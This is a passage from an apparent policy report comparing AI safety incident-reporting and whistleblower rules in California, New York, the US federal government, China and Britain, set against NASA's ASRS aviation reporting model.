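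The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and even the versions sent to legislators and the governor may leave out whatever companies describe as trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the office to produce an anonymised, combined summary of the incidents each year, with the first due on 1 January 2027. Legislators might learn from a yearly total whether incidents are becoming more common, but an engineer at another company would learn much more from a single detailed account of the kind NASA prints in CALLBACK.

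SB 53 protects some employees against their employers better than ASRS protects pilots against their airlines. It covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Larger developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it a monthly update.

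That list of protected recipients doesn't include the Office of Emergency Services, which collects incident reports. An employee who reported to that office would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. That law might protect her if she thought her employer had broken the rules, but a surprising test result doesn't necessarily involve a violation.

Once an employee shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The engineer who left a password in an old file would not qualify for this protection, because a refused login to a billing database is far from a catastrophic risk and her company probably does not train frontier models. If she did qualify, her employer could not justify dismissing her simply by pointing to her mistake.

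The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that outside firms that test models get no protection from retaliation, even though they may be the first to see dangerous behaviour. It also finds that the consequences of a report are unclear.

### New York and Washington

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It requires large developers to report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

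Congress has passed nothing comparable. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes two 2024 bills that would have established or explored voluntary reporting at NIST: the Secure AI Act, from Senators Warner and Tillis, and Representative Ross's AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act. These bills were the closest Congress came to the NIST hub, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The broader FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals had not become law by early December 2026 either. The SAFE AI proposal is unrelated to the SAFE exchange.

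The White House has done slightly more. In 2024 its memoranda required government contractors to report "serious AI incidents" to federal agencies. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a mature federal capacity to respond to AI incidents. Wei and Heim took this to mean mostly security incidents. NIST has since planned its guidance on incident response, and in October 2026 it joined the National Security Agency and CISA in publishing the voluntary practices for developers of advanced agents.

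Those practices are the closest any of these governments has come to covering what ASRS covers, because they invite companies to share near misses. None of the three agencies licenses AI developers, so a company has less to fear from them than from the AI Office. But the invitation is to companies rather than individual employees, so the decision to report would fall to the billing engineer's manager, who had already decided to say nothing.

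### China and Britain

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to report "illegal content" to the government and to give users a way to report problems. The first requirement is mainly a tool for controlling what models produce. It would cover a banned political text written by a chatbot, but might not cover a faulty diagnosis.

In early 2026, Britain still had no AI bill that could introduce the legal duty proposed by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The government funds the Centre's Loss of Control Observatory, but that does not require any department to report failures of its own AI, which was the first of Shaffer Shane's three steps.
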